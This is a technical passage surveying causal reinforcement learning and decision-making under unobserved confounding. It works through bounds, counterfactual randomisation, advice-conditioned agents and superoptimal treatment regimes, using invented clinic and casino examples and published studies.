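If the analyst assumes a limit below 1.92, the intervals do not overlap and treating no one wrongly appears better. The correct limit of 9 gives intervals that contain the true rates but are only slightly narrower than the worst-case ones. The analyst cannot learn Γ from the files, so they have to judge how strongly the doctor might have responded to things nobody recorded. The method would be more informative if the files contained most of what the doctor used, but the doctor in this example relies almost entirely on a hidden variable.

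Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou (2018) use this kind of limit to choose a policy in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*. Their method compares each candidate with a baseline, such as current practice, under every pattern of confounding within the limit. It picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement, or keeps the baseline if no candidate is sure to improve on it. Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline if the assumed limit is correct, apart from errors due to limited data.

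In the clinic, the natural baseline is the doctor, whose recovery rate of 0.635 is visible in the files. With an assumed limit of Γ = 9, the rate could be as low as 0.289 if everyone is treated and 0.417 if no one is, so the method keeps the doctor. With Γ = 1.5, treating no one appears to guarantee a rate of at least 0.688, so the method would replace the doctor. But that guarantee holds only if the assumed limit is high enough, and here the recovery rate would fall to 0.55.

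Similar caution is possible in long tasks. Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a program that learns the long-run value of each action in video games. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) modified it to look for a policy that is safe in the worst environment compatible with the records. They report that, on twelve Atari games with hidden confounders, their version consistently outperformed standard DQN when the recorded player and the learner had different inputs. This comparison shows that ignoring confounding hurts performance, but it doesn't show how close the cautious policy comes to what an agent could learn by playing.

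### Using confounded records to start an experiment

If experiments are possible but expensive, the agent could first learn from the records and then use its own experience to correct what it learned. Bareinboim and colleagues call this problem causal offline-to-online learning.

In the clinic, an agent that treated the files as data it had collected itself would do worse than one that started with no data. It would begin with an estimated recovery rate of 0.52 with the drug and 0.75 without it. If it always chose the option with the higher estimate, it would withhold the drug. Its estimate for no drug would gradually fall towards the true value of 0.55, but that is still above 0.52, so the agent would almost certainly never try the drug.

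Some exploration would eventually fix this, but slowly. Suppose the agent chooses at random for one patient in ten and otherwise takes the option that looks better. On average, it would need 10,000 patients to overcome the misleading start. By then it would have given the drug to 500 patients and withheld it from 9,500. Both estimates, calculated from these patients and the old files, would be 0.56.

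In *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim (2017) propose a safer use of the records. Their agent takes only the bounds from the records. It then explores optimistically, choosing the action with the highest value still plausible given its own results. The bounds limit this optimism by capping each action's plausible value at its upper bound.

Suppose another clinic gave an old drug to 80 per cent of its patients, and 40 per cent of them recovered. The recovery rate from giving everyone the old drug must be between 0.32 and 0.52. If a new drug has a true rate of 0.60, the agent can stop testing the old one once its own trials reliably show that the new drug's rate is above 0.52. In the original clinic, the upper bounds are 0.76 and 0.875, both above anything the agent could achieve, so they don't rule out either option. Using these bounds still does no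 harm, unlike using the raw averages. Schulte and Poupart describe a later version by Zhang and Bareinboim that uses such bounds for sequences of decisions.

Old records can contribute more if the agent now observes what they omit. In *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*, Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020) give the example of chemotherapy records from which privacy rules have removed patients' socioeconomic characteristics. These may have affected both the doses and the results, but a new system could have access to them. The paper assumes that the expected reward of each action is a weighted sum of d features, of which the records contain only L. Fitting the records with those L features gives biased weights, but the bias follows a known formula, so the fit provides L equations that the true weights must satisfy. The agent then has only d − L unknowns to learn for each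 action.

The clinic provides a small example. Suppose it begins to measure severity, but the old files still lack it. About 90 per cent of the patients who got the drug were severe, so their recovery rate gives one equation:

0.9 × (rate for severe) + 0.1 × (rate for mild) = 0.52

An experiment that measures one of the two unknown rates also determines the other. An error of 0.02 in the agent's estimate for severe patients makes the implied rate for mild patients wrong by 0.18, while the same error in its estimate for mild patients makes the implied rate for severe patients wrong by only about 0.002. The agent should therefore try the drug on mild patients, which the doctor rarely did.

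The files don't contain the 90 per cent figure. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn such figures by asking the old decision-maker about cases in which the agent now sees every feature. They prove that using the equations reduces the reward lost during learning, and that the size of the reduction depends on how many features the records contain. The method does not help in the original clinic, where severity remains hidden from the agent.

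### Rewards for making progress

In longer tasks, an agent may have to take many steps before it learns whether it did well. Reward shaping speeds this up by adding small rewards for progress. A standard form gives each state s a potential φ(s), an estimate of how promising the state is, and changes the reward to

r′ = r + φ(next state) − φ(current state)

Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the potentials at the start and end. With the final potential fixed at zero, the best policy stays the same, but the agent may find it sooner. The ideal potential for a state is the highest total reward the agent could expect from that state onwards, but the agent doesn't yet know this value.

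Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, estimate an upper limit on this quantity from recordings. They extend the worst-case bounds to sequences, where b is the largest possible reward for one step and V̄(s) is the limit for state s:

V̄(s) = max over x of [P(x | s) × (average recorded reward + average V̄ of the next state) + P(not x | s) × (b + highest V̄ of any next state)]

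The first part of the formula uses what happened when the demonstrator took action x. The second assumes the best possible result whenever the demonstrator did something else. In the one-step clinic, the formula gives the larger of 0.76 and 0.875. With recordings of several demonstrators, the method takes the lowest limit for each state, since all the limits are valid.

The example of a walking robot shows why the raw records are not enough. The robot takes small or big steps, and when it is unstable, a hidden variable determines which size will steady it. One demonstrator senses the right size and always uses it, while another always uses the wrong one. The learner can't sense the right size, so it should try to remain stable. The table shows how valuable each state appears.

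| Source of the estimate | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| True value for the learner | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Raw records of the competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Raw records of the incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 |
| Causal upper limit | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Potentials from the competent demonstrator's records would give the robot no reward for becoming stable, and those from the incompetent demonstrator's records would penalise it for doing so. The causal limit is far above the true values, but it correctly favours stability, and its difference of 0.5 between the stable and unstable states matches the true difference.

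Li and colleagues then tested their method in four small grid worlds where wind could push the agent off course. The demonstrators could sense the wind, but the recordings did not include it. In two worlds, one demonstrator took a safe route around lava, and another took a risky northern route, moving only when the wind was still. The recordings made the northern route look good. A learner that used them directly for shaping kept trying that route without sensing the wind, and the resulting penalties slowed its learning. Shaping with the causal limit efficiently led to the best policy for an agent that can't sense the wind. In a fourth world, with no lava and wind equally likely from every direction, all the shaping methods performed about the same.

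The comparison with a learner that had no shaping is less informative, because that learner assumed rewards between 0 and 1, while most rewards in these worlds were negative. Li and colleagues therefore expected it to do badly. They also prove a bound on the reward their own learner loses. In an episode of H steps, the bound grows as H⁵ for certain clearly inferior choices and as H⁶ for other choices. This guarantee requires potentials that are never below the true optimal values, so the method uses an upper limit instead of a best guess. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) applies automatic shaping to continuous control, where actions can vary smoothly.

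The remaining grid world had three coins. The demonstrators could collect all of them by waiting for the right wind. For an agent that couldn't sense the wind, only the middle coin was worth the risk. The learner with causal shaping found the best policy available to it and skipped the other two coins.

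## Asking for the human's intended action before acting

The agent that skipped two of the three coins might have done better if, before each move, it had asked a demonstrator who could feel the wind which way they would go. The answers would have varied with the wind, and the agent could have used them without knowing why they varied.

An advice-conditioned policy takes the human's intended action as an extra input and may choose a different one. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) argue that human input can remain useful even when the agent has a complete and correct model of its environment. This contrasts with the common view that people are dispensable once they have helped a system learn how its environment works. The idea goes back to a thought experiment about a casino.

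### A casino that exploits its customers

The gamblers described earlier, from *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* by Bareinboim and colleagues, choose between two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, whoever is playing. Sober gamblers choose M1 when the lights are steady and M2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers do the reverse. The machines can sense who is drunk, and the casino exploits the pattern by setting these chances of winning:

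| Situation | M1 | M2 | Gambler's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, steady lights | 0.10 | 0.50 | M1 |
| Sober, blinking lights | 0.50 | 0.10 | M2 |
| Drunk, steady lights | 0.40 | 0.20 | M2 |
| Drunk, blinking lights | 0.20 | 0.40 | M1 |

The four situations are equally likely, so the average payouts are easy to check:

- Gamblers who follow their inclination win with probability (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15.
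- Gamblers who always play M1 win with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30. Always playing M2 or tossing a coin gives the same result.
- Gamblers who always go against their inclination win with probability (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.45.

The law in this example requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent. An inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random measures exactly 30 per cent and finds nothing wrong, although ordinary customers win only half as often. The casino exploits a link between a gambler's situation and the machine they play, and random assignment breaks that link.

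In every row of the table, the machine that the gambler would not have chosen pays more, so a player who always reverses their inclination does as well as one who can see all the hidden causes. The player can identify the better machine from the inclination alone, even though it doesn't reveal the whole situation. A gambler drawn to M1, for example, may be sober under steady lights or drunk under blinking ones.

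A standard bandit algorithm learns which of several options pays best by playing them repeatedly. Here both machines pay 0.30 on average, so more plays never reveal a better one. The best possible play averages 0.45, so the algorithm misses an average of 0.15 per play. Its regret, the total reward missed this way, grows in proportion to the number of plays, and the expected regret after 1,000 plays is 150. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that plays each machine about as often as that machine seems likely to be the best, had an average regret of 150.47 in the paper's simulations.

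This measure of regret is stricter than the usual one because it compares the algorithm with a player who sees the hidden causes. Compared with the best single machine, the algorithm would have no regret. It fails under the stricter measure because none of the rules it evaluates depends on the gambler's inclination.

The problem also arises when the machines' win rates differ. In a second version of the casino, gamblers who follow their inclination win with probability 0.40 on M1 and 0.15 on M2, while random assignment gives 0.35 for M1 and 0.375 for M2. M1 therefore looks better in the casino's records, even though M2 wins more often in an experiment. The best policy is again to reverse every choice. Gamblers drawn to M1 then win with probability 0.60 and those drawn to M2 with probability 0.30, for an average of 0.45.

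### Recording the intention before randomising

A standard bandit algorithm looks for the action a with the highest E[Y | do(a)], which averages over everyone. Bareinboim and colleagues replace this with the regret decision criterion, under which the agent chooses the a that maximises

E[Y_a | X = x]

The intended action is x, and Y_a is the outcome that action a would produce. The expression is the average result of action a among people who were about to choose x. If a and x differ, this quantity is counterfactual because it combines the action people would have taken with the result of a different one. Statisticians call it the effect of treatment on the treated. Bareinboim and colleagues rename the rule the counterfactual decision criterion in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

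If a equals x, ordinary records are enough, because the people in them did what they intended. For the other combinations, the agent needs an experiment:

1. Let the person reach a decision, but stop them before they carry it out.
2. Record the intended action.
3. Choose the actual action at random.
4. Record the outcome next to both the intended and the actual action.

This procedure is called counterfactual randomisation. A conventional trial leaves out the second step, so it gives only the average over all intentions.

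In the invented clinic, such an experiment would find these recovery rates:

| | Agent gives the drug | Agent withholds the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor intends to give it | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Doctor intends to withhold it | 0.68 | 0.75 |

A conventional trial would show only the column averages, 0.60 and 0.55. The full table shows that the agent should follow the doctor in both cases, which gives a recovery rate of 0.635. The agent has no data on severity and doesn't need to know that it is the hidden cause. The clinic's agent learns to accept the doctor's choices by the same procedure that leads the gamblers to reverse theirs.

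The experiment relies on two assumptions, which *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) illustrates with a computer in a car's steering wheel that senses which way the driver is turning and can change the direction. The computer must sense the driver's choice accurately, and the road conditions must not change before it intervenes. Similarly, the clinic's doctor must report what they would really have done, and the patient's condition must not change between the doctor's answer and the treatment. Whether the doctor's report is accurate is a separate empirical question. The paper shows that the computer's interventions can estimate the counterfactual quantity for a single action, but leaves open whether this also works for several actions in a row.

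Bareinboim and colleagues tested the criterion by building it into Thompson sampling. One version treated the intention as an additional input. Another also started with the payout rates of ordinary customers and gave extra weight early on to the option that seemed better. The table shows the average regret over 1,000 plays:

| Algorithm | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
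| With the intention as an input | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| With the intention and past records | 0.94 | 4.71 |

Most of the improvement comes from recording the human's intended action. Past records and the extra weighting mainly reduce how much the agent has to learn by trial and error.

### Combining records, experiments and intentions

With more than two options, the agent must learn which action is best for each action the human might intend, because it can't simply do the opposite. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) expands the casino to four machines. Each combination of drunkenness and blinking lights draws the gambler to a different machine. Gamblers win with probability 0.20 if they follow their inclination and 0.40 if they play at random. For each inclination, one of the other machines pays out with probability 0.60. To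 find it, the agent must learn the payout rates for sixteen combinations of intended machine and machine played.

Ordinary records supply the four combinations in which the two agree. A conventional experiment also helps, because its average for machine x is a weighted average over the gamblers' intentions i:

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_i E[Y_x | X = i] · P(i)

Suppose the experiment gives 0.40 for machine 0 and the records give 0.20 for gamblers who intended to play it. The agent has tried machine 0 with gamblers who intended to play machines 1 and 2, and they won with probability 0.30 and 0.50. Each intention is equally common, so the rate for those who intended to play machine 3 must be

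(0.40 − ¼ × (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50)) / ¼ = 0.60

The agent has found a good option without trying it, but the method magnifies errors. An error of 0.02 in the experimental average becomes 0.08 in the result. With only two machines, the equation has a single unknown, so records and an ordinary experiment are enough to solve it even if nobody recorded the human's intentions.

Forney and colleagues also estimate each combination by comparing the equations for different machines. They then average these estimates with the agent's own results, giving more weight to the less variable ones. The comparison uses other machines' results to estimate how common an intention is, so it seems to add little if the agent already knows this.

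Over 3,000 plays, the agent that combined all three kinds of data had an average regret of 42.23, compared with 65.04 for an agent that used records and intentions but no experimental data. By the same arithmetic as before, an algorithm that ignored intentions would have a regret of about 600. Combining the data speeds up learning, but using intentions again reduces regret the most.

### Advice when the agent already has a complete model

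Unlike the casino agents, which still have something to learn, the agent that Zhang and Bareinboim consider already knows exactly how every observed and hidden variable affects the results of its actions. It does not know the current values of the hidden variables. In the clinic, this agent would know the whole recovery table but not whether the next patient's case was severe, so without advice it still could not do better than 0.60.

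Zhang and Bareinboim compare two types of agent. The experimental agent chooses each action based on the states it has observed and its own past actions. The counterfactual agent also uses the human's intended actions up to and including the current one.

The paper first proves that the best counterfactual policy is never worse than the best experimental one, because a counterfactual agent can ignore the advice and copy any experimental policy. This holds even if the human is usually wrong. However, the proof only compares the best possible policies. A counterfactual agent that is still learning may do worse at first because it has more combinations to try.

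They also prove that advice is dispensable if no hidden variable affects the human's choice. In that case, the human's intention depends only on what the agent also observes, and on chance. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the best counterfactual policy, which uses the human's real intentions.
2. Replace each intention with a random one, drawn with the probabilities that the human would have in the observed state.
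3. The invented intentions have the same relationship to the states and rewards as the real ones, so the policy earns the same reward on average. The experimental agent can therefore achieve this reward without asking anyone.

For example, the clinic's agent would gain nothing from asking the doctor if both relied on the same blood test and the doctor saw nothing else.

Zhang and Bareinboim also describe advice as indispensable whenever a hidden variable affects the human's choice, but the theorem does not establish this converse. Weak advice may contain some information about the hidden variable without ever changing the agent's best action, so the size of the gain depends on more than whether the hidden variable affects the human's choice.

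### How much past advice the agent must remember

Planning is easiest in a Markov decision process, where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Zhang and Bareinboim show that a problem with advice can still have this form if the hidden variables take new, independent values at each step and affect only the human's choice, the current reward and the next state. The agent then treats the observed state and the intended action as a single state, such as "low hormone level, physician intends to give the drug". It can use standard planning methods and ignore all earlier advice.

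Earlier advice can matter if a hidden variable affects both the current state and the human's choice in it. In the paper's counterexample, the human's choice depends on the observed state and two hidden coin tosses, one of which also helped to produce that state. The agent can't infer the other toss from the current intention alone. If it remembers the previous state, intention and action, it can work out the toss that affected the state, then use the current intention to infer the other. An experimental agent in the same environment still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so taking advice can make planning harder.

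In general, the agent must keep a probability for each possible value of the hidden variables and update it by Bayes' rule after every new state and intention. In the version of the clinic where the disease comes back in attacks, suppose the doctor intends to give a patient the drug and independently decides the same at the next attack. The probability that the patient is severe then rises from 0.9 to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The agent treats the doctor's intentions as evidence even when it overrules them, but it doesn't treat its own choices as evidence, so it avoids the self-delusion described earlier.

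### A physician whose advice is best reversed

Zhang and Bareinboim's main example is a physician who sees a patient regularly. At each visit, the physician measures the patient's corticosteroid level, decides whether to give a drug, and then records whether the patient is healthy. The physician also knows whether the patient's mood is positive or negative and whether the patient is wealthy or poor. The hospital hides both facts from its automated agent for privacy reasons. All four combinations are equally likely at every visit. If the steroid level is low, the chances of being healthy are:

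| Patient | With the drug | Without the drug | Physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood, wealthy | 0.9 | 0.2 | No drug |
| Positive mood, poor | 0.2 | 0.9 | Drug |
| Negative mood, wealthy | 0.3 | 0.8 | Drug |
| Negative mood, poor | 0.8 | 0.3 | No drug |

The physician always makes the worse choice. The average for their choices is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.25, and the average for the alternatives is 0.85. The physician is equally mistaken when the steroid level is high, where the chances are slightly lower. The average immediate reward, or chance of being healthy at that visit, is:

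| Policy | Low steroid level | High steroid level |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the physician | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Always give the drug | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Never give the drug | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Do the opposite of the physician | 0.85 | 0.75 |

An agent that ignores the physician can't improve the immediate reward, because both treatments are equally good on average at each steroid level. It can only try to keep the level low, since the average reward is 0.10 higher at a low level. When the level is low, the next level is low with probability 0.9 without the drug and 0.7 with it. When the level is high, the next level is low with probability 0.3 without the drug and 0.8 with it. The agent should therefore give the drug only when the level is high. In the long run, this policy keeps the level low at 89 per cent of visits, compared with 73 per cent under random treatment, which raises the average reward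 by less than 0.02 per visit.

The counterfactual agent does the opposite of what the physician intends. It can work out from the steroid level and the intention which of two groups the patient is in. One group contains patients who are positive and wealthy or negative and poor, and the other contains patients who are positive and poor or negative and wealthy. The agent never learns the patient's mood or wealth separately, but the group is enough to identify the better treatment.

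Zhang and Bareinboim also simulated agents that had to learn the model as they went. The average rewards were 19.2 for the physician, 49.2 for random treatment, 50.2 for the experimental agent and 79.3 for the counterfactual agent. If these figures are healthy visits per hundred, they are three to four points lower than the long-run averages that the probabilities above imply. The physician scored about 30 points below random treatment and the counterfactual agent about 30 points above it, which matches the calculation.

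When the agents knew the model in advance, the ranking was the same. The paper reports cumulative rewards in the thousands, but a single run with rewards of 0 or 1 and the stated discount factor of 0.99 could not total more than 100, so only the relative sizes are informative. The counterfactual agent earned 62 per cent more than random treatment, and the experimental agent 0.1 per cent more. Letting the experimental agent use its full history made almost no difference.

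Ordinary records of the physician's decisions and their results can also speed up learning. A counterfactual agent that started with 5,000 such records settled on its policy after 2 episodes, while one that started with none took 25. The agent can learn from the records what happens when it follows the physician, so it only has to experiment with overruling the physician.

The example supports Zhang and Bareinboim's claim that advice can help even if the human decides less accurately than the agent. But the size of the gain depends on the physician being wrong about every patient, which is unlikely in practice. The clinic's more realistic doctor raises the recovery rate only from 0.60 to 0.635.

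### Limiting how often the agent asks

A system that asks a person before every action is not fully autonomous, and the person's time costs money. Where advice adds nothing, the designer can remove the human without losing performance. Elsewhere, more autonomy means lower performance, and Zhang and Bareinboim let the designer choose the trade-off by setting a limit δ on the share of the time the agent may use advice.

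Their hybrid agent looks at the current state and decides whether to ask. If it asks, it acts as a counterfactual agent, and otherwise it acts as an experimental one. To find the best policy, the method calculates how often each combination of state, intention, action and mode should occur, with later steps counting for less. Three constraints apply:

- The agent uses advice in at most a share δ of the total discounted time.
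- When it hasn't asked, its action can't depend on the human's intention.
- Its decision to ask can depend on the current state but not on the intention.

The last two constraints prevent the agent from using advice before asking for it. They also make the problem harder to solve. Without a limit on advice, the best policy can be found with a linear programme, but the hybrid version requires non-convex polynomial optimisation.

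The table gives the results for the physician example. The gain is the improvement over the experimental agent, as a share of the improvement that unlimited advice would bring:

| Limit on advice | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 88 per cent |

Advice raises the average immediate reward by 0.30 at both steroid levels, so the agent has no especially good moment to ask. This is why the gain is roughly proportional to the limit.

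In other problems, a hybrid agent could save more of the human's time. Suppose the clinic's agent sees a blood test that is right 90 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to the doctor's. If the test indicates a severe case and the doctor disagrees, the case is equally likely to be severe or mild. The drug is still the better choice at those odds, so the agent can give it without asking whenever the test indicates a severe case. If the test indicates a mild case and the doctor disagrees, the odds are again even, and the agent should give the drug it would otherwise have withheld. The agent therefore needs to ask only about the half of patients whose test indicates a mild case. The total gain from asking is small, from 0.635 to 0.6395, but limiting the agent to asking about 50 per cent of patients would not reduce it.

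### Which counterfactual quantities an experiment can measure

Counterfactual randomisation measures a quantity that many researchers had thought experiments could not measure. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask which other counterfactual quantities an experiment can sample, and call these quantities realisable. They start from the premise that each unit, such as a patient or a play on a slot machine, can go through each causal mechanism only once. A patient who has reacted to a drug cannot go back and react to its absence, and may have changed by the time the drug wears off.

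Raghavan and Bareinboim derive a simple test from this. Take the variables in the quantity and everything that influences them, and note the conditions under which the quantity requires each one. If any variable would have to occur under two different conditions for the same unit, no experiment can sample the quantity. If none would, an agent with full experimental control can sample it. For the clinic, the test gives these answers:

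| Quantity for one patient | Realisable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's intention, and recovery under the treatment the agent assigns | Yes | The doctor decides once and the patient responds once |
| Recovery with the drug and recovery without it | No | The patient would have to respond twice |
| The doctor's intention, recovery under the intended treatment, and recovery under the other one | No | The patient would have to respond twice |

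The agent can therefore learn how often patients recover when it overrules the doctor. It can't observe whether a particular patient would have recovered under the doctor's choice, but average recovery rates are enough to choose a policy.

Raghavan and Bareinboim also extend counterfactual randomisation to cases where an experimenter can change an action or attribute for one of the mechanisms that respond to it and leave it unchanged for the others. For example, an auditor who suspects that an automated speeding camera is biased against red cars can change the car's colour in the footage. The camera's program then receives the altered colour, while the car's speed still reflects how other drivers reacted to its real colour.

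This can improve on a policy that uses only the intended action. In their example, someone wants to limit her time on a social media platform that may be exploiting her habits. Each evening she can use the platform on a phone or a computer, and her choice affects both the advertisements she sees and whether she stays within her limit. She first notes which device she feels like using, then logs in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisement appears, and finally decides again which device to use. The advertisement gives her more information about the hidden causes. Her chance of staying within the limit depends on the strategy:

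| Strategy | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow the inclination | 0.65 |
| Choose a device at random | 0.70 |
| Use the inclination to decide | 0.75 |
| Use the inclination and the advertisement | 0.80 |

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no realisable strategy does better in single-decision problems with this structure. Extending the result to sequences of decisions remains an open problem. An algorithm that used the inclination and the advertisement as ordinary inputs, ignoring their causal relationship, had much higher regret.

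The test requires a correct causal diagram, and the experimenter must be able to carry out the necessary interventions. Measuring a realisable quantity may also take many attempts, because the sampling procedure assigns values at random and discards any unit whose values don't match the quantity of interest. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* leaves these discarded attempts out of its count of experimental rounds, so a real trial could need many more participants than the number of rounds it reports.

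## Estimating from trials and records when to overrule the human

Counterfactual randomisation requires a special experiment, and few hospitals have data from one. But many have ordinary records, and some also have results from a conventional trial. Statisticians have worked out when such data are enough to decide in which cases a policy should overrule the doctor.

### The superoptimal regime

Statisticians call a policy for assigning treatments a regime. The conventional optimal regime looks at a patient's recorded characteristics l and chooses the treatment a with the highest

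E[Y_a | L = l]

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, add the treatment x that the human intends to give, and choose the a with the highest

E[Y_a | X = x, L = l]

They call the result the superoptimal regime. It applies the rule from the casino example separately to each type of patient. Like the counterfactual agent, it can ignore the advice, so on average it does at least as well as the conventional optimal regime. It can also give x every time, so it does at least as well as the human.

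The superoptimal and conventional regimes coincide if the human's choice carries no information about how patients would respond beyond what L already contains. Analysts who learn a treatment rule from records alone usually assume this. Stensrud and colleagues point out that a doctor who claims to know something useful that the records lack is disputing this assumption. If the assumption holds, the conventional rule does at least as well as the doctor. An analyst can avoid the assumption by learning the rule from a randomised trial, but the rule is then not guaranteed to beat the doctor. If the superoptimal regime turns out better than the conventional one, some hidden variable must link the human's choice to how patients respond, and measuring it could improve decisions further.

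With two treatments, the superoptimal regime gives one of three instructions for each type of patient: follow the conventional rule, do what the doctor intends, or do the opposite. Stensrud and colleagues illustrate the last with the case of the nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis. In their account, hospitals sent women who were likely to need surgery to elite maternity wards, where physicians operated with unwashed hands after performing autopsies. Both these women and those sent elsewhere would have done better if the hospitals had swapped their assignments. Stensrud and colleagues suggest looking for such reversals routinely, as a sign that a whole practice may be based on a mistake.

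The doctor can use the regime without telling the program what they intend to do. The program can display its recommendation for each possible intention, and the doctor can check whether it would overrule theirs. If the doctor then departs from the recommendation, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Combining a trial with ordinary records

As in the four-machine casino, a trial's average outcome for a treatment is a weighted average over what people intended. With two treatments, subtracting the contribution of patients who would have received the treatment anyway, which is known from ordinary records, leaves the outcome for everyone else:

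E[Y_a | X ≠ a] = (E[Y_a] − E[Y | X = a] · P(X = a)) / P(X ≠ a)

For the invented clinic with q = 0.9, the trial averages (0.60 with the drug, 0.55 without) and the recovery rates in the files (0.52 and 0.75) give the two missing rates:

- Patients the doctor would leave untreated, if they got the drug: (0.60 − 0.52 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.68
- Patients the doctor would treat, if they went without: (0.55 − 0.75 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.35

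Counterfactual randomisation would find the same rates, so the policy should again follow the doctor in both cases. But here nobody had to record an intention during the trial.

A simpler comparison is enough to choose an action. Stensrud and colleagues show that the policy should follow the doctor whenever the doctor's overall success rate is at least as high as the trial average for the treatment the doctor rejected. The doctor's rate is 0.635, above the trial averages of 0.60 with the drug and 0.55 without it, so the policy should follow the doctor whether the doctor intends to give the drug or withhold it. The comparison works because giving everyone the drug would change treatment only for patients the doctor would leave untreated, so those patients account for the whole difference between 0.635 and 0.60.

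The guarantee covers only the true superoptimal regime, and an estimate of it can be wrong. Suppose the clinic has its thousand files and a trial that gave the drug to 500 patients. The difference of 0.035 then has a standard error of about 0.027, so the estimate would wrongly favour overruling the doctor about one time in ten. In those cases everyone would get the drug, and the recovery rate would fall to 0.60. Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge that an estimated regime can do worse than the humans it replaces, and leave methods for controlling this risk to future work.

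The trial and the records must also come from the same population. A three-arm trial ensures this by assigning patients at random to one treatment, to the other, or to whatever their doctor prefers. Doctors must also keep choosing treatments in the same way. Suppose a study finds that doctors systematically choose the wrong treatment for some group of patients. If the doctors read the study and correct themselves, a policy that still reverses their choices will do harm. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have intended had they not seen the results, which assumes that doctors can answer accurately.

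The formula fails with three or more treatments. Suppose doctors choose each of three treatments for a third of their patients. A trial finds an average recovery rate of 0.60 for treatment C, and the records show 0.66 among patients whose doctors chose it. The other two groups must then average 0.57 on C, but both might recover at 0.57, or one at 0.30 and the other at 0.84. The policy depends on the two separate rates, and the data give only one equation for them. Laurendeau and colleagues show that an experiment that records intentions works with any number of treatments, but that extending the three-arm design to more treatments does not work if nobody records intentions.

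### Using an instrument in place of the trial

Many treatments have no suitable trial, but an instrument can sometimes substitute for one. An instrument is a variable that influences which treatment people get but affects the outcome only through the treatment.

Stensrud and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in 450 villages in northern Sumatra. Researchers supplied vitamin A for preschool children to randomly chosen villages, but not every child there took it. The instrument is whether a village was supplied. In 1997 Balke and Pearl calculated that giving vitamin A to every child would change twelve-month survival by between −19.46 and +0.54 percentage points, so the data can't establish whether every child should get it.

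They do establish what to do for the children who took the supplement. No child could take it in villages without a supply, so survival there gives the average for no treatment. That is the only trial result the formula needs to estimate how the takers would have fared without the supplement. Vitamin A raised their survival by an estimated 0.32 percentage points. There is no matching average for treating every child, so the effect on the children who went without could be anywhere from −33 to +0.69 points.

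Most instruments change the treatment of only some people, so extending the result to everyone else requires further assumptions. Stensrud and colleagues make such assumptions in studying 13,011 deteriorating patients assessed for intensive care at 48 British hospitals. The treatment was admission within four hours, which 10,478 patients received, and the instrument was whether more or fewer intensive care beds than usual were occupied. The policies could also use age, sex and a score for organ failure.

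| Policy | Estimated seven-day survival | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Conventional optimal regime | 0.93 | 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Superoptimal regime | 0.97 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Superoptimal regime that also uses bed occupancy | 0.98 | 0.77 to 1.00 |

Bed occupancy can make the doctor's decision more informative. If doctors admit everyone on quiet days but only severe cases on busy ones, an admission on a busy day indicates a severe case. Occupancy alone gives no information about how ill the patient is, so it cannot improve the conventional regime.

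The estimates favour the superoptimal regime, but its interval includes the 0.86 that the hospitals already achieved, so the study doesn't establish an improvement. The recorded decisions also reflect a shortage of beds as well as the doctors' wishes, so a future doctor's answer to "would you admit this patient promptly?" would match them only if the doctor allowed for that shortage.

### Proxy variables

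Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, call the same kind of policy a super-policy and estimate it from records that include imperfect proxies for the hidden variable. One of their examples is deep brain stimulation, where patients with conditions such as Parkinson's disease may decide when to switch on the device. The patients know how they feel, which the device does not measure. Their medical history and self-reported anxiety before treatment both reflect this hidden state.

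The method needs two such traces, or proxies. The first, Z, may be related to the treatment decision but must not affect the outcome directly. The second, W, may be related to the outcome but must not be affected by the treatment. Z and W must also be unrelated to each other once the hidden variable and the recorded characteristics are held fixed.

Suppose the invented clinic's files contain two blood tests, Z and W. Each indicates severity correctly 90 per cent of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the doctor sees neither. The analyst doesn't know how accurate the tests are. Among patients who got the drug, the files would show:

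| Result of test Z | Share with a "severe" result on test W | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.890 | 0.502 |
| Mild | 0.500 | 0.600 |

The analyst looks for a bridge function b, which assigns a number to each result of test W so that the average of these numbers matches the recovery rate in both rows:

0.890 · b(severe) + 0.110 · b(mild) = 0.502

0.500 · b(severe) + 0.500 · b(mild) = 0.600

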